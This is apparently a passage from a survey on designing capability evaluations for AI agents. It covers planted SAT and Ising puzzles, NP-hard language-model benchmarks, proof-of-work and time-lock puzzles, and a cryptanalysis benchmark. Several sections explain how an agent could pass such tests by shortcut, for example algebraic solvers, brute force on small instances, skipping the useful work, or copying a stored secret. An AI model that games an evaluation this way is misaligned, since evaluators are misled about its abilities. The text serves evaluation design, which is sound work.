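These conclusions come from a calculation in statistical physics, backed by experiments. Mathematicians had proved the equivalence of planted and random networks for only part of the range. The calculation also depends on a symmetry of random networks, in which no color is favored over another at any node. Random 3-SAT lacks this symmetry, because a variable that appears mostly as "x is true" is biased towards true. Krzakala and Zdeborová state that their results don't apply to it.

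Quiet planting in 3-SAT requires choosing clauses more carefully. In *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013) describe each planting rule by the probability it gives to each pattern of agreement between a clause's literals and the planted solution. They define the rule's distribution complexity, r, as the smallest number of literals in a clause that one must examine together to detect any bias. Three simple rules for 3-SAT each have a different value of r.

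| Clauses the designer keeps | Patterns left | Chance that a literal agrees | Chance that two literals both agree or both disagree | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one literal agrees | 7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 |
| One or two literals agree | 6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| One or three literals agree | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

Under the second rule, majority voting is useless because each literal agrees exactly half the time. But two literals in the same clause match only a third of the time, so each clause gives weak evidence about pairs of variables. There are about n²/2 pairs, and any one of them may never appear twice, so a solver has to combine this evidence across the whole formula. Under the third rule, pairs also look random, and only all three literals taken together carry information.

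Known methods need roughly n^(r/2) clauses to find the planted solution, with some exceptions described below, but on the order of n log n clauses are enough to make that solution unique. A designer would want to choose a number of clauses between these two. Ignoring constant factors, for r = 4 and 10,000 variables, the known methods need about 100 million clauses, while about 100,000 are enough to determine the answer.

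Feldman and colleagues proved that this gap exists for statistical algorithms. Such an algorithm works from the answers to queries about randomly drawn clauses, such as the share that contain "x₁₇ is true", and never examines the list of clauses directly. Majority voting is a statistical algorithm, and so are versions of most standard methods in machine learning and optimization, including simulated annealing and gradient methods. Statistical algorithms need about n^(r/2) clauses even if each answer is quite detailed. The bound depends on no unproved assumption but, as with VP ≠ VNP, it covers only a restricted kind of computation.

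The bound also matters to cryptographers. In 2000 Oded Goldreich proposed a function in which each output is a fixed combination of a few randomly chosen bits of a secret input. Recovering the input amounts to solving a planted puzzle, so Feldman and colleagues present their theorem as evidence that the function is hard to reverse.

Until recently, there was no quiet way to plant more than one solution of the designer's choosing. Developers of SAT solvers want one because a solver's heuristics may exploit puzzles whose planted solutions are nearly identical. Under the earlier rules, the pattern of agreement in a clause did not depend on which variables the clause contained. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that this independence rules out a second solution that differs from the first in exactly k variables, where k is the number of literals per clause. They therefore use an error-correcting code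 to choose a pattern that depends on the variables. A code with k-bit words, t bits of information and a minimum distance of r between words allows up to 2ᵗ − 1 planted solutions with complexity r.

Planting more solutions makes them harder to hide. With seven literals per clause, the Hamming code has t = 4 and r = 3, so a designer can plant 15 solutions, but the theorem's guarantee holds only up to about n^1.5 clauses. A single solution can have r = 7, which extends the guarantee to about n^3.5 clauses. The designer can choose how the solutions differ from one another but has to shift the whole set at random, since a solver could test any solution fixed in advance. A program of the US defense research agency DARPA used these formulas to test solvers, and Ahmadi and colleagues report that the formulas were among the hardest in the program.

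The same work contains a theorem about formulas with a huge number of solutions. That theorem assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, so it lost its support when the hypothesis was disproved in October 2026. The bound for quiet planting doesn't use the hypothesis and still holds.

### Methods that the lower bounds miss

A solver can break the third rule in the table with school algebra, even though it has the highest complexity. If an odd number of literals agree in every clause, each clause is equivalent to an equation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is true" means that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is odd. If another clause implies that x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is even, adding the two shows that x₁ + x₄ is odd, because x₂ and x₃ each occur twice and cancel. Gaussian elimination repeats this step until every variable is known. For 1,000 variables, it takes around a billion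 elementary operations, which a computer can do in about a second.

The resulting problem, XORSAT, is therefore easy, even though no efficient statistical algorithm solves it at this density. Feldman and colleagues knew this and excluded Gaussian elimination from their claims. They call linear equations of this kind the only known problem on which statistical algorithms do so much worse than algorithms in general. Excluding the method precisely was difficult. In an earlier version of their work, they conjectured that the bound held for all algorithms, except on planting rules with a simple algebraic form. Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett disproved this with an algorithm that fixes the values of some variables and applies Gaussian elimination to what remains.

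One remedy is to add noise. Suppose the designer replaces 2 percent of the clauses with random ones. Half of these will have the wrong parity, so 1 percent of the equations are false, and a single false equation can spoil the calculation. With 1,000 variables, a solver could keep picking sets of 1,000 equations until every equation in a set is true. This happens about once in 23,000 tries, which is feasible for a computer. With 10,000 variables, the solver would need 10,000 true equations, and the chance is less than one in 10⁴³. Noise also complicates verification because the hidden assignment now violates a few constraints. The verifier must either accept nearly perfect solutions or compare the answer with the planted one.

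If the hidden assignment must satisfy every clause, r can equal k only by using these equations. Otherwise r is at most k − 1, so getting r = 4, as in the example with 10,000 variables, requires clauses with five literals each.

Researchers had come to treat lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms as good predictions of where all efficient methods fail. For a long time, the only known exception was Gaussian elimination on noiseless equations modulo 2. In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, Zadik, Song and colleagues (2022) found another exception, unrelated to such equations.

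Zadik and colleagues studied a problem about points in d-dimensional space. Every point lies at exactly +1 or −1 along one hidden direction, and its position in all other directions is random. Given the points, the solver has to find the direction and each point's label, +1 or −1. The best previous efficient method needed about d² points. Earlier work had proved that methods based on low-degree polynomials can't do better, and that sum-of-squares methods, a powerful family from convex optimization, fail at a closely related task with fewer than about d^1.5 points. Zadik and colleagues solved the problem with d + 1 points, which in 100 dimensions means 101 points instead of roughly 10,000.

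Any 101 points in 100 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the solver can compute 101 multipliers, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the points zero. The labels are the points' positions along the hidden direction, so the same multipliers make the weighted sum of the labels zero. The solver then needs to find a list of +1s and −1s whose weighted sum is zero, which can be written as a search for a short vector in a lattice. The LLL algorithm, a fast method from 1982, usually finds only moderately short vectors in high dimensions, but here the right vector is so much shorter than all the others that LLL finds it.

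Like Gaussian elimination, this method fails with a small amount of noise, because it requires labels of exactly +1 or −1. With enough noise, a closely related problem is provably hard if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Zadik and colleagues still consider the restricted lower bounds meaningful but advise care when a problem has no noise.

An evaluator should be even more cautious, because these theorems establish how much computation particular families of methods need, and an agent with a command line can run any method. If the planted puzzle has exact algebraic structure, the agent may only need to recognize that structure and call a library routine.

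### Planting with a cryptosystem

A designer can also plant a solution by encrypting it, so that the puzzle's hardness rests on an assumption cryptographers have tested extensively. Mandrà, Munoz-Bauza and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols*, did this with the McEliece cryptosystem, which dates from 1978 and has no known efficient quantum attack. They wanted puzzles for comparing quantum devices and other specialized hardware. They criticized quiet planting because its properties hold for typical instances as the number of variables goes to infinity, which is little help with small and medium-sized puzzles.

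An Ising instance is a set of two-valued variables, called spins, and a formula that gives each setting of the spins an energy. The solver must find the lowest-energy setting. In the McEliece system, the sender uses a public key to turn a k-bit message into a longer codeword of N bits, then flips t of those bits at random. The holder of the private key can correct the errors efficiently. To anyone else, the code should look random, and no efficient method is known for correcting errors in a random code.

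Each bit of the codeword depends on whether the sum of certain message bits is odd or even. Mandrà and colleagues turn each condition into one term of the energy formula, so the energy rises with the number of codeword bits a guess gets wrong. The true message gets only the t flipped bits wrong, and the codewords are far enough apart that every other message gets more than t wrong. The designer therefore knows the planted solution and that it is unique, and finding it amounts to breaking the cryptosystem with only the public key.

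They then measured two ways of solving the puzzles. Parallel tempering, one of the best local search methods for such problems, took time proportional to 2ᵏ, which is no better than trying every message. They could test it only for k between 16 and 28. Stern's algorithm is a well-known attack on McEliece that refines the method of picking equations and hoping they are free of errors. In theory, its running time grows as 2^(0.056N), and they measured 2^(0.061N). Even at k = 16, it was about 100 times faster than parallel tempering.

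The difference is enormous for larger puzzles. One of the codes used to test Stern's algorithm had N = 512, with k up to 404. At k = 404, local search would face 2⁴⁰⁴ possibilities, while the theoretical exponent for Stern's algorithm is about 28, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. A designer who had tested the puzzle only with general-purpose solvers would have greatly overestimated its difficulty. The amount c in a hardness guarantee must therefore be based on the best known attack, with a margin for better ones.

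McEliece puzzles can meet that standard if they are large enough. Mandrà and colleagues estimate that Stern's algorithm would need more than 10²² years to break the smallest version proposed for practical use (N = 3,488) on Frontier, a supercomputer that performs over 10¹⁸ operations a second. An easier version, which theoretically takes 2⁶⁴ operations to break, would take their program about 20,000 days on one processor, or 20 days on a thousand. A designer can therefore choose from a range of difficulties with known computing requirements, which quiet planting doesn't provide.

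A planted puzzle based on a cryptosystem is only as secure as that cryptosystem. An earlier group had planted solutions with the Merkle–Hellman cryptosystem, which hides a message in a subset-sum puzzle, where the solver must pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Attackers can recover the message from the public key alone, because the list retains traces of the special sequence used to generate it. Disguising an easy problem without relying on a tested hardness assumption is even less secure. Mandrà and colleagues scrambled a trivially easy energy formula with a random matrix. The result had the features that usually defeat local search, but a solver who knew the original formula could undo the scrambling with simple linear algebra.

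### What the NP-hard label promises

Several benchmarks for language models use puzzles from NP-hard problems and present this as a source of lasting difficulty. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP, which helps a designer who needs a fast verifier. Like P ≠ NP, NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so it does not guarantee that instances of a given size, or those from a particular generator, are hard.

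*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (NPPC; Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides generators and verifiers for 25 NP-complete problems, most with about ten levels of difficulty. The generators guarantee at least one solution and can produce as many fresh instances as an evaluator wants, so models can't rely on memorized answers. Yang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on 12 of the problems, with 90 instances per level and no tools. At the highest level, nearly all scores fell to around 10 percent or lower. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model overall, scored at most 15 percent on 3-SAT. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on one string problem, where it solved more than half of the hardest instances.

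Yang and colleagues also argue that tools can't defeat the benchmark, since no known program solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. That argument doesn't hold for the levels they published. Their hardest 3-SAT instances have 80 variables and 80 clauses. A random clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so a random guess satisfies all 80 clauses with probability (7/8)⁸⁰, or about one in 44,000. A program that guessed at random would usually find a solution within seconds. Other puzzles in the benchmark are just as small.

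| Puzzle | Largest published size | What a simple program has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT (Yang and colleagues) | 80 variables, 80 clauses | Guess at random, with about one guess in 44,000 succeeding |
| Bandwidth: order the nodes of a network so that linked ones are close together (Yang and colleagues) | 8 nodes | Try up to 40,320 orders |
| Subset sum (Yang and colleagues) | 600 numbers, none above 2,000 | Keep a table of at most 1.2 million possible totals |

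Yang and colleagues can generate larger instances, which would be enough for some problems but not for 3-SAT if they kept the ratio of one clause per variable. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest for ordinary SAT solvers near 4.267 clauses per variable, where the chance that a formula has a solution drops sharply from almost 1 to almost 0. Well below that ratio solutions are plentiful, and well above it a solver soon runs into a contradiction.

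In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) used this peak to test whether models reason or rely on surface statistics. They generated about 5,000 random formulas with between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. In one version, the model had to choose dishes for a group of people so that at least one of each person's likes or dislikes was respected. The formulas weren't planted. Some had no solution, and a SAT solver supplied the correct answers.

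GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas far from the critical ratio, but their accuracy fell to about 10 percent near it. They also did better on formulas with many solutions. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate in the hard region than the others were in the easy ones, and its written reasoning resembled a systematic search that backtracks from dead ends. Newer models have long since surpassed these models too.

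The study used the right distribution, but its formulas had at most ten variables, so a computer can instantly check every possible assignment (at most 1,024). The low scores show that early-2025 models made mistakes in long chains of steps, but they are weak evidence about computational hardness, which begins to matter only for much larger formulas. If an agent could write a short program, the same test would measure whether it thought to do so.

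EHOP, a 2025 benchmark by Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, presents three NP-hard problems as everyday stories. Greedy heuristics, which take the best-looking option at each step and never reconsider, often beat the language models. So an optimization problem can be NP-hard and still have instances on which a very simple method does well.

### P2NPCBench and its easy twins

Comparing an NP-complete problem with an easy one that looks almost the same tests more directly whether hardness itself affects models. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) makes this comparison with P2NPCBench, which has 12 families that each pair an NP-complete problem with a similar problem in P. For example, coloring a network with three colors is NP-complete, but with two colors a program can alternate between them along the links.

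The benchmark contains 2,114 problem statements. A language model rewrote each statement for up to ten rounds to remove familiar textbook wording, trying to make a panel of four coding models fail. Automatic checks were supposed to ensure that the answer and the type of problem stayed the same. The tested models wrote a Python program for each statement, which counted as correct only if it passed every test case.

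The average pass rate across 12 models was 35.4 percent on the NP-complete versions and 63.8 percent on the easy ones. Every model did worse on the NP-complete versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with pass rates of 68.4 and 94.4 percent respectively.

The models mostly failed to write a correct program, and correct programs for NP-complete problems are probably harder to write. The other results don't support attributing the difference to the computation these problems require. Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased the average on the NP-complete versions only from 28.5 to 31.9 percent. Of the failed test cases on those versions, 22.7 percent ran out of time, 33.2 percent gave wrong answers, and 44.1 percent crashed, nearly half of the crashes because the code was malformed or cut off. Sayeedi and colleagues had also run an exact solver on all the tests, so a computer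 could solve them all.

Wording affected accuracy about as much as the type of problem did. The models solved 61.4 percent of the NP-complete versions and 86.0 percent of the easy ones with the original statements, but 41.9 and 56.4 percent with the final rewritten statements. Rewriting left the underlying mathematics unchanged but lowered accuracy by about 20 to 30 points, and it reduced the gap between the two types from 24.6 points to 14.5. Sayeedi and colleagues infer that part of the original gap came from familiarity with standard phrasings.

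Some failures may also come from errors in the benchmark. Human reviewers checked 480 of the rewritten statements and removed 20 that no longer matched the original problem. If the unchecked statements have the same error rate, about 70 faulty ones remain.

In three-dimensional matching, the solver has to combine items from three groups into triples without using any item twice. The models passed 64.4 percent of these statements, the highest rate for any NP-complete problem in the benchmark, and 69.6 percent of the easy twin, which has only two groups. Sayeedi and colleagues suspect that the rewritten statements still contain a recognizable shortcut, but they don't identify it. The NP-completeness of three-dimensional matching doesn't rule out such a shortcut.

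## Proof-of-work and time-lock puzzles

Hash puzzles have practically none of the structure that solvers can exploit in planted puzzles, so cryptographers can calculate almost exactly how much computation it takes to solve one.

### The hash puzzle and its bound

In the hash puzzle, as in Bitcoin, the solver tries different strings until one, joined to the verifier's random challenge, gives a hash that begins with k zero bits.

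To prove a bound, cryptographers replace the hash function with an ideal random one. *Proof of Work Without All the Work* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2017) states the assumption that the first time anyone computes the function on an input, the output is uniformly random and independent of all other outputs, and that the same input always gives the same output afterward. An untried string then succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, whatever the solver knows. The chance that q different strings all fail is (1 − 1/2ᵏ)^q, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 1/2ᵏ)^q. This is at most q/2ᵏ, and very close to it when q is much smaller than 2ᵏ.

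With k = 40, 2ᵏ is about 1.1 trillion. A machine that makes a billion tries a second takes about 18 minutes to make that many, and one that makes a trillion a second takes 1.1 seconds. By then, either machine has a 63 percent chance of having succeeded. If the evaluator stops both after one second, the slower one has about a 0.09 percent chance and the faster one about 60 percent, although they may be running the same program. The bound applies to the number of hash computations, so it gives no minimum time unless the evaluator knows the solver's hardware. Skill doesn't help, because no way of choosing the strings is better than any other.

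Real hash functions such as SHA-256 are fixed public programs, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. Komargodski and colleagues describe the substitution as heuristic. A designer who uses SHA-256 assumes that nobody has a faster way to find suitable inputs than trial and error. Bitcoin miners would profit greatly from finding one.

### Preparing in advance and solving in bulk

Proof-of-work puzzles began as a remedy for junk mail. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that the sender of each email compute a "pricing function" of the message, the recipient and the time. Such a function must be moderately easy to compute and very easy to check, and computing it for many messages must take proportionally more work than for one. One candidate was taking a square root modulo a large prime. For a 1,024-bit prime, the known methods need about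 a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one.

Dwork and Naor also warned against functions that become easy to compute after preparation. Suppose every puzzle asks for numbers from the same fixed list that add up to a new total. A solver can do one large calculation on the list, store the results and answer each later puzzle much faster. Dwork and Naor weren't very worried about someone finding a faster method, since a spammer who sent only a few messages would do little harm and one who sent many would attract attention. Evaluators have more reason to worry, because using a faster method once is enough to produce a false pass.

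Jakobsson and Juels (1999) turned these requirements into a definition in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*. A puzzle is (w, p)-hard if a solver that performs at most w steps on average between the verifier's first message and the end of the exchange passes with probability at most p, up to a negligible amount. Before the exchange begins, the solver may compute without a time limit, but its memory limits how many results it can store. The email scheme is vulnerable to such preparation because a spammer can prepare a large batch of messages for a chosen future sending time. A fresh random challenge from the verifier prevents this.

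In Jakobsson and Juels's example puzzle, the verifier hashes a random string and reveals the hash and all but k bits of the string. The solver must recover the missing bits. Jakobsson and Juels give the probability of passing with w hashes as 1/(2ᵏ − w), but that is the chance that the next guess is right after w wrong ones. A solver who computes up to w hashes and can then submit one unchecked guess passes with probability (w + 1)/2ᵏ. For k = 20 and w = 524,288, the published formula gives about one in half a million, while the corrected one gives about one half. A designer who relied on the published formula would greatly overestimate the puzzle's security.

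Solving in bulk matters most for client puzzles, which a web server under attack makes visitors solve before it serves them. Suppose a thousand servers each pick a secret 40-bit string and publish its hash. An attacker can find all thousand secrets by hashing every 40-bit string once, the same work as an exhaustive search for one secret. If each server mixes its own random challenge into the hash, the attacker has to repeat the search for every server.

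*Security Notions and Generic Constructions for Client Puzzles* (Chen, Morrissey and colleagues, 2009) formally defines difficulty and unforgeability, meaning that only the server can issue puzzles it will later accept. But a definition that covers one puzzle at a time doesn't guarantee that solving n puzzles takes n times as much work as solving one. *Stronger difficulty notions for client puzzles and denial-of-service-resistant protocols* (Stebila, Kuppusamy and colleagues, 2011) therefore defines difficulty for attackers with more computing power than a single puzzle requires. An evaluator who gives an agent a hundred attempts, or a hundred related tasks, needs this stronger kind of definition.

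Komargodski and colleagues define hardness for their matrix puzzle against an adversary that can do any polynomial amount of preparation before the random seed arrives. After that, if the honest solver takes T steps, the adversary gets T^(1−δ), for any δ above zero. The puzzle is hard if every such adversary passes less often than the honest solver. With T equal to a trillion and δ = 0.1, the adversary has about 63 billion steps, or a sixteenth of the honest amount. The definition therefore doesn't exclude a method that is only twice as fast. Komargodski and colleagues also give a stricter version, in which an adversary that does half the work has at most half the chance of passing.

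Komargodski and colleagues define hardness for many puzzles at once by letting an adversary watch a long run of honest solutions, prepare, and then receive a batch of fresh seeds together. The puzzles are hard in this sense if the adversary still succeeds no faster than an honest solver. Bitcoin's hash puzzle meets this condition if the hash function behaves randomly, since each try is independent of earlier ones. Komargodski and colleagues only conjecture that their own puzzle meets the condition.

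### Proofs of work from worst-case assumptions

*Proofs of Useful Work* (Ball, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hash function with problems whose difficulty complexity theorists had studied for their own sake. In one of them, Orthogonal Vectors, the solver is given two lists of n binary strings and must decide whether there is a pair, one from each list, with no position where both strings contain a 1. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps, and theorists conjecture that no method is substantially faster when the strings are somewhat longer than log n.

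This is a worst-case conjecture, but a puzzle needs random instances that are hard. The conversion from worst-case to random instances uses polynomials. For two strings u and v, the product of (1 − uᵢvᵢ) over every position i is 1 if the strings never have a 1 in the same position, and 0 otherwise. Summing these products over all pairs counts the pairs with no shared 1. The sum is also defined when the entries are arbitrary numbers modulo a large prime, so the verifier can fill the lists with random numbers and ask for the value.

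A solver for these random instances can be used to solve any instance. The reduction writes the original lists as one long row of numbers x, chooses a random row r of the same length, and runs the solver on x + r, x + 2r, x + 3r and so on. Each of these inputs looks completely random on its own. Along this line, the formula is a polynomial in one variable, with degree at most twice the length of the strings. For strings of length 40, 81 correct values therefore determine the whole polynomial, including its value at x, the wanted count. If the solver sometimes makes mistakes, the reduction needs more values and a way to correct errors. Ball and colleagues later proved that solving many challenges together does not substantially reduce the total computation.

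A much faster way to solve such a puzzle would teach complexity theorists something important, whereas a fast method for SHA-256 puzzles would show only that one function is weak. But conjectures of this kind can lose their support too. *Towards Permissionless Consensus in the Standard Model via Fine-Grained Complexity* notes that the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture follows from the strong exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 refuted that hypothesis, as the blog Computational Complexity reported. The algorithm doesn't by itself solve Orthogonal Vectors any faster, but the conjecture can no longer rest on the hypothesis. Ball, Rosen and colleagues can also build puzzles on other problems, such as finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

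The guaranteed gap is modest. With a million strings in each list, a solver needs on the order of a trillion steps, which a single computer can manage. That is enough for a puzzle, which is meant to be solved, but it is far fewer steps than breaking an encrypted message should take.

Ball and colleagues put "useful" in their paper's title because they hoped solvers could work on problems that somebody wanted solved. Komargodski and colleagues report that Ball and colleagues withdrew the claim of usefulness in a later version, because a solver had to work through many instances to prove that it had solved one.

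The matrix puzzle is an attempt to improve on this. In its simplest form, the solver adds completely random noise to both tables before multiplying them, so any fast way of passing would also be a fast way of multiplying random tables. Removing the noise to get the useful product takes two more multiplications, so a solver who cheats by skipping this step avoids two-thirds of the work. Low-rank noise takes little computation to remove, but it allows the shortcut with tables full of zeros.

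The final design keeps the low-overhead noise, which adds only a few percent to the work when removed, and hashes the intermediate results of the calculation as well as the final one. Multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows in blocks of 100 by 100 produces a million intermediate blocks. Each comes from multiplying two blocks that look fully random on their own. However, the blocks are related to one another, so the guarantee depends on a new conjecture that nobody can exploit these relations to save time.

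### Puzzles that take a set number of steps in a row

A hash puzzle gives little control over how long a solution takes, because a thousand machines finish about a thousand times sooner than one. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a certain date. They rejected using a key short enough to find by search, because the search can also be split among machines and a lucky solver may find the key early. They instead proposed a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

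The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times. The result is the remainder of 2 raised to the power 2ᵗ after division by n. The maker can find it without doing all t squarings, because anyone who knows (p − 1)(q − 1) can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

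If p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. With t = 10, the solver starts from 2, squares ten times modulo 77, and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, this saves the maker nearly all the work, however large t is.

The guarantee rests partly on an assumption. Computing (p − 1)(q − 1) from n is provably as hard as factoring n, but a solver doesn't strictly need that number, and nobody has proved that every other method takes t sequential squarings. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that there seems to be no faster way and that they knew of no obvious way to split the work among many computers.

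The maker of a time-lock puzzle can set the number of squarings exactly but can control the solving time only approximately, because some computers are faster than others. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner expected this variation to be manageable, reasoning that consumers' machines were within a small constant factor of the speed of those available to intelligence agencies. Even so, they thought the method might be best suited to puzzles lasting less than a month.

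### LCS35

Three years later, Rivest set a puzzle, known as LCS35, that was meant to last 35 years. MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science had filled a time capsule to celebrate its 35th anniversary in April 1999, and the capsule was to stay closed until someone solved the puzzle. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he chose the puzzle's length. He estimated that a computer of the day could do 3,000 squarings a second in Java, and assumed that computers would become 22 percent faster each year until 2012 and 7.5 percent faster each year after that. Over 35 years, this came to about 80 trillion squarings.

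Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the solution on April 15, 2019, about 15 years early. Fabrot's software had run for three years and three months, according to *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019). A team led by Simon Peffers finished on May 10 after only two months, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a specific calculation.

The reported running times imply the following speeds.

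| | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion squarings |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for a 1999 computer | 3,000 | about 845 years |
| Speed forecast for 2019 | about 65,000 | about 39 years |
| Fabrot's software | about 780,000 | 3 years and 3 months |
| The Peffers team's FPGA | about 15 million | 2 months |

Rivest said the estimate was within a factor of two, which is fair if one compares the 20 years from 1999 to 2019 with the intended 35. The forecast of computing speed was much further off. Fabrot's program ran about 12 times faster than the forecast for 2019, and the FPGA about 230 times faster. Part of the difference came from software, because the estimate assumed Java, while Fabrot used an optimized arithmetic library on an ordinary desktop processor.

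However, no one announced a factorization of n or a way around the squarings in 20 years, and both solutions came from carrying out all 80 trillion in order. The error was in the conversion from steps to years, which had never been proved.

The mathematical guarantee also depends on a modulus that nobody can factor. A 2019 hacking contest reused the LCS35 puzzle with a weaker modulus. *Time Capsule* (goulov and ice, 2019) describes solving it by factoring the modulus, which made the long calculation unnecessary. The contest recorded 120 solves. Its organizers evidently intended the shortcut, since they told contestants that they wouldn't need even 20 years, but a careless designer could choose a weak modulus by accident.

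Rivest issued a successor in 2019. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that it requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, with a 3,072-bit modulus. At the speed of the 2019 FPGA, it would take around 150 years, not counting the extra time each squaring takes with a longer modulus. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) puts the expected time at 15 years or more, which again assumes faster machines. Rivest also invited solutions to shorter "milestone" versions, which will show how quickly solvers are improving.

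### Tying the delay to a chip

*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (Sayadi, Jin et al., 2026) argues that most earlier designs are really "step-lock" puzzles, because they fix the number of steps but not how long each step takes. Its alternative requires the solver to use one particular chip containing a physical unclonable function, a circuit in which tiny manufacturing variations determine a random-looking response to each input. Nobody can get a response faster than the circuit produces it, and a second chip from the same factory gives different responses.

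The puzzle maker feeds the chip a random input from a fixed range and derives a key from the exchange. The solver must query the same chip with one input after another until it finds the right one. If each query took a millisecond and there were a million possible inputs, the search would last up to 1,000 seconds, and more computers wouldn't shorten it. A single search may end early by luck, so Sayadi and colleagues combine many independent puzzles. The standard deviation is about 58 percent of the average time for one search, but only about 6 percent for 100 searches in a row.

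This approach adds the assumption that nobody can copy the chip or predict its responses with software. Machine-learning attacks have been especially effective against chips of this type, and Sayadi and colleagues acknowledge that designing one that resists them remains an open problem. Their prototype confirmed the predicted timing but was not meant to show resistance to such attacks. The solver also needs the physical chip, so this approach can't produce a puzzle that anyone can download and solve.

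### What a pass certifies

Hash puzzles have the tightest guarantee of any task discussed so far. In the random-function model, brute force takes about 2ᵏ tries and no other method takes fewer, so the lower bound practically equals the known upper bound. A designer can also generate new instances freely and double the difficulty by adding one bit. The bounds match just as closely for time-lock puzzles if the assumption about squaring is correct.

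For some measurements, an evaluator wants a lower bound on computation. In the early 1990s, computer scientists worried that vendors were tuning their machines to do well on standard speed tests. Cai, Lipton and colleagues (1993), in *Towards uncheatable benchmarks*, used cryptographic assumptions to design tests that a machine could pass only by doing the computation. Ar and Cai (1993), in *Uncheatable Benchmarks Using Numerical Instability*, followed with what they called the first practical version. These tests exclude shortcuts by design, much like the tests an AI evaluator might hope for. They worked because they were meant to measure computing speed, which is directly related to a lower bound on computation.

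Proof-of-work puzzles measure computing power rather than dangerous ability. A short loop of code solves the 40-bit hash puzzle, so passing depends on the speed of the solver's machine, however much or little the solver knows about computer security. Ali and colleagues write in their survey that such a puzzle shows that the solver can spend a certain amount of resources within a certain time. An evaluator could reasonably infer little more from a pass than that the agent had access to computing power and could run a simple program.

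Attaching a hash puzzle to a more interesting task doesn't make that task harder. Komargodski and colleagues describe a trivial proof of useful work in which the solver performs a useful task and separately solves a hash puzzle that takes a similar amount of work. A cheat can skip the useful task and submit only the puzzle's answer, with the same chance of passing for about half the work. If the verifier also checks the useful result, the useful task is still only as hard as it was on its own. Likewise, a hacking task with a hash puzzle attached would take more computation to pass but no more hacking.

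Some of Dwork and Naor's pricing functions come closer to linking a pass with something the solver has. They include a "shortcut", a secret that lets its holder evaluate the function with little computation, so that a post office could approve bulk mailings. In one design with k = 10, the holder needs about ten multiplications, while everyone else needs about a thousand tries. If k were 60, a quick answer would be strong evidence that the solver had the secret, unless it had factored a very large number. But the secret is a list of numbers, so an agent could have copied it from a file.

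## Cryptanalysis tasks, in which the model attacks the assumption itself

A proof-of-work puzzle leaves no room for skill, because its designer assumes that nobody can do better than brute force. Cryptanalysis is the search for faster methods. In a cryptanalysis task, the evaluator gives a model a cryptographic scheme that was once proposed for real use and asks for a working attack. These tasks come closer to a formal guarantee than any other kind of capability task, because if brute force would take longer than the model has, the model can pass only by using a faster method, and finding such methods is the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

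### How CryptanalysisBench works

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 of these tasks, each built around one scheme. Nearly all the schemes come from four competitions in which NIST invited cryptographers to propose new standards and look for faults in one another's proposals. Any weakness in a scheme is therefore one that its designers overlooked, whereas the author of a capture-the-flag task deliberately plants the weakness.

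The agent receives the scheme's source code and chooses one of the task's security games, such as recovering a secret key or forging a message. The game runs in a separate container, which holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The agent has two hours to write an attack script that works without further help. The verifier then runs the script against freshly drawn secrets and checks whether it wins, so a script with a stored key would fail and nobody has to judge whether the attack is convincing.

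In some games the attacker only has to tell which of two messages the challenger encrypted, so a random guess wins half the time. For these, the verifier plays 20 games and requires at least 17 wins, which a guesser achieves about once in 800 attempts. Cryptographers would consider an attack that won 75 percent of its games a serious break, but it would pass this test only about 23 percent of the time.

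The tasks fall into two main groups. The first covers 49 schemes that already have a published practical attack. The second covers the other 142, for which Fluri and colleagues found no published attack practical enough to run within the limits. They test most of these 142 schemes at full strength and in three weakened versions.

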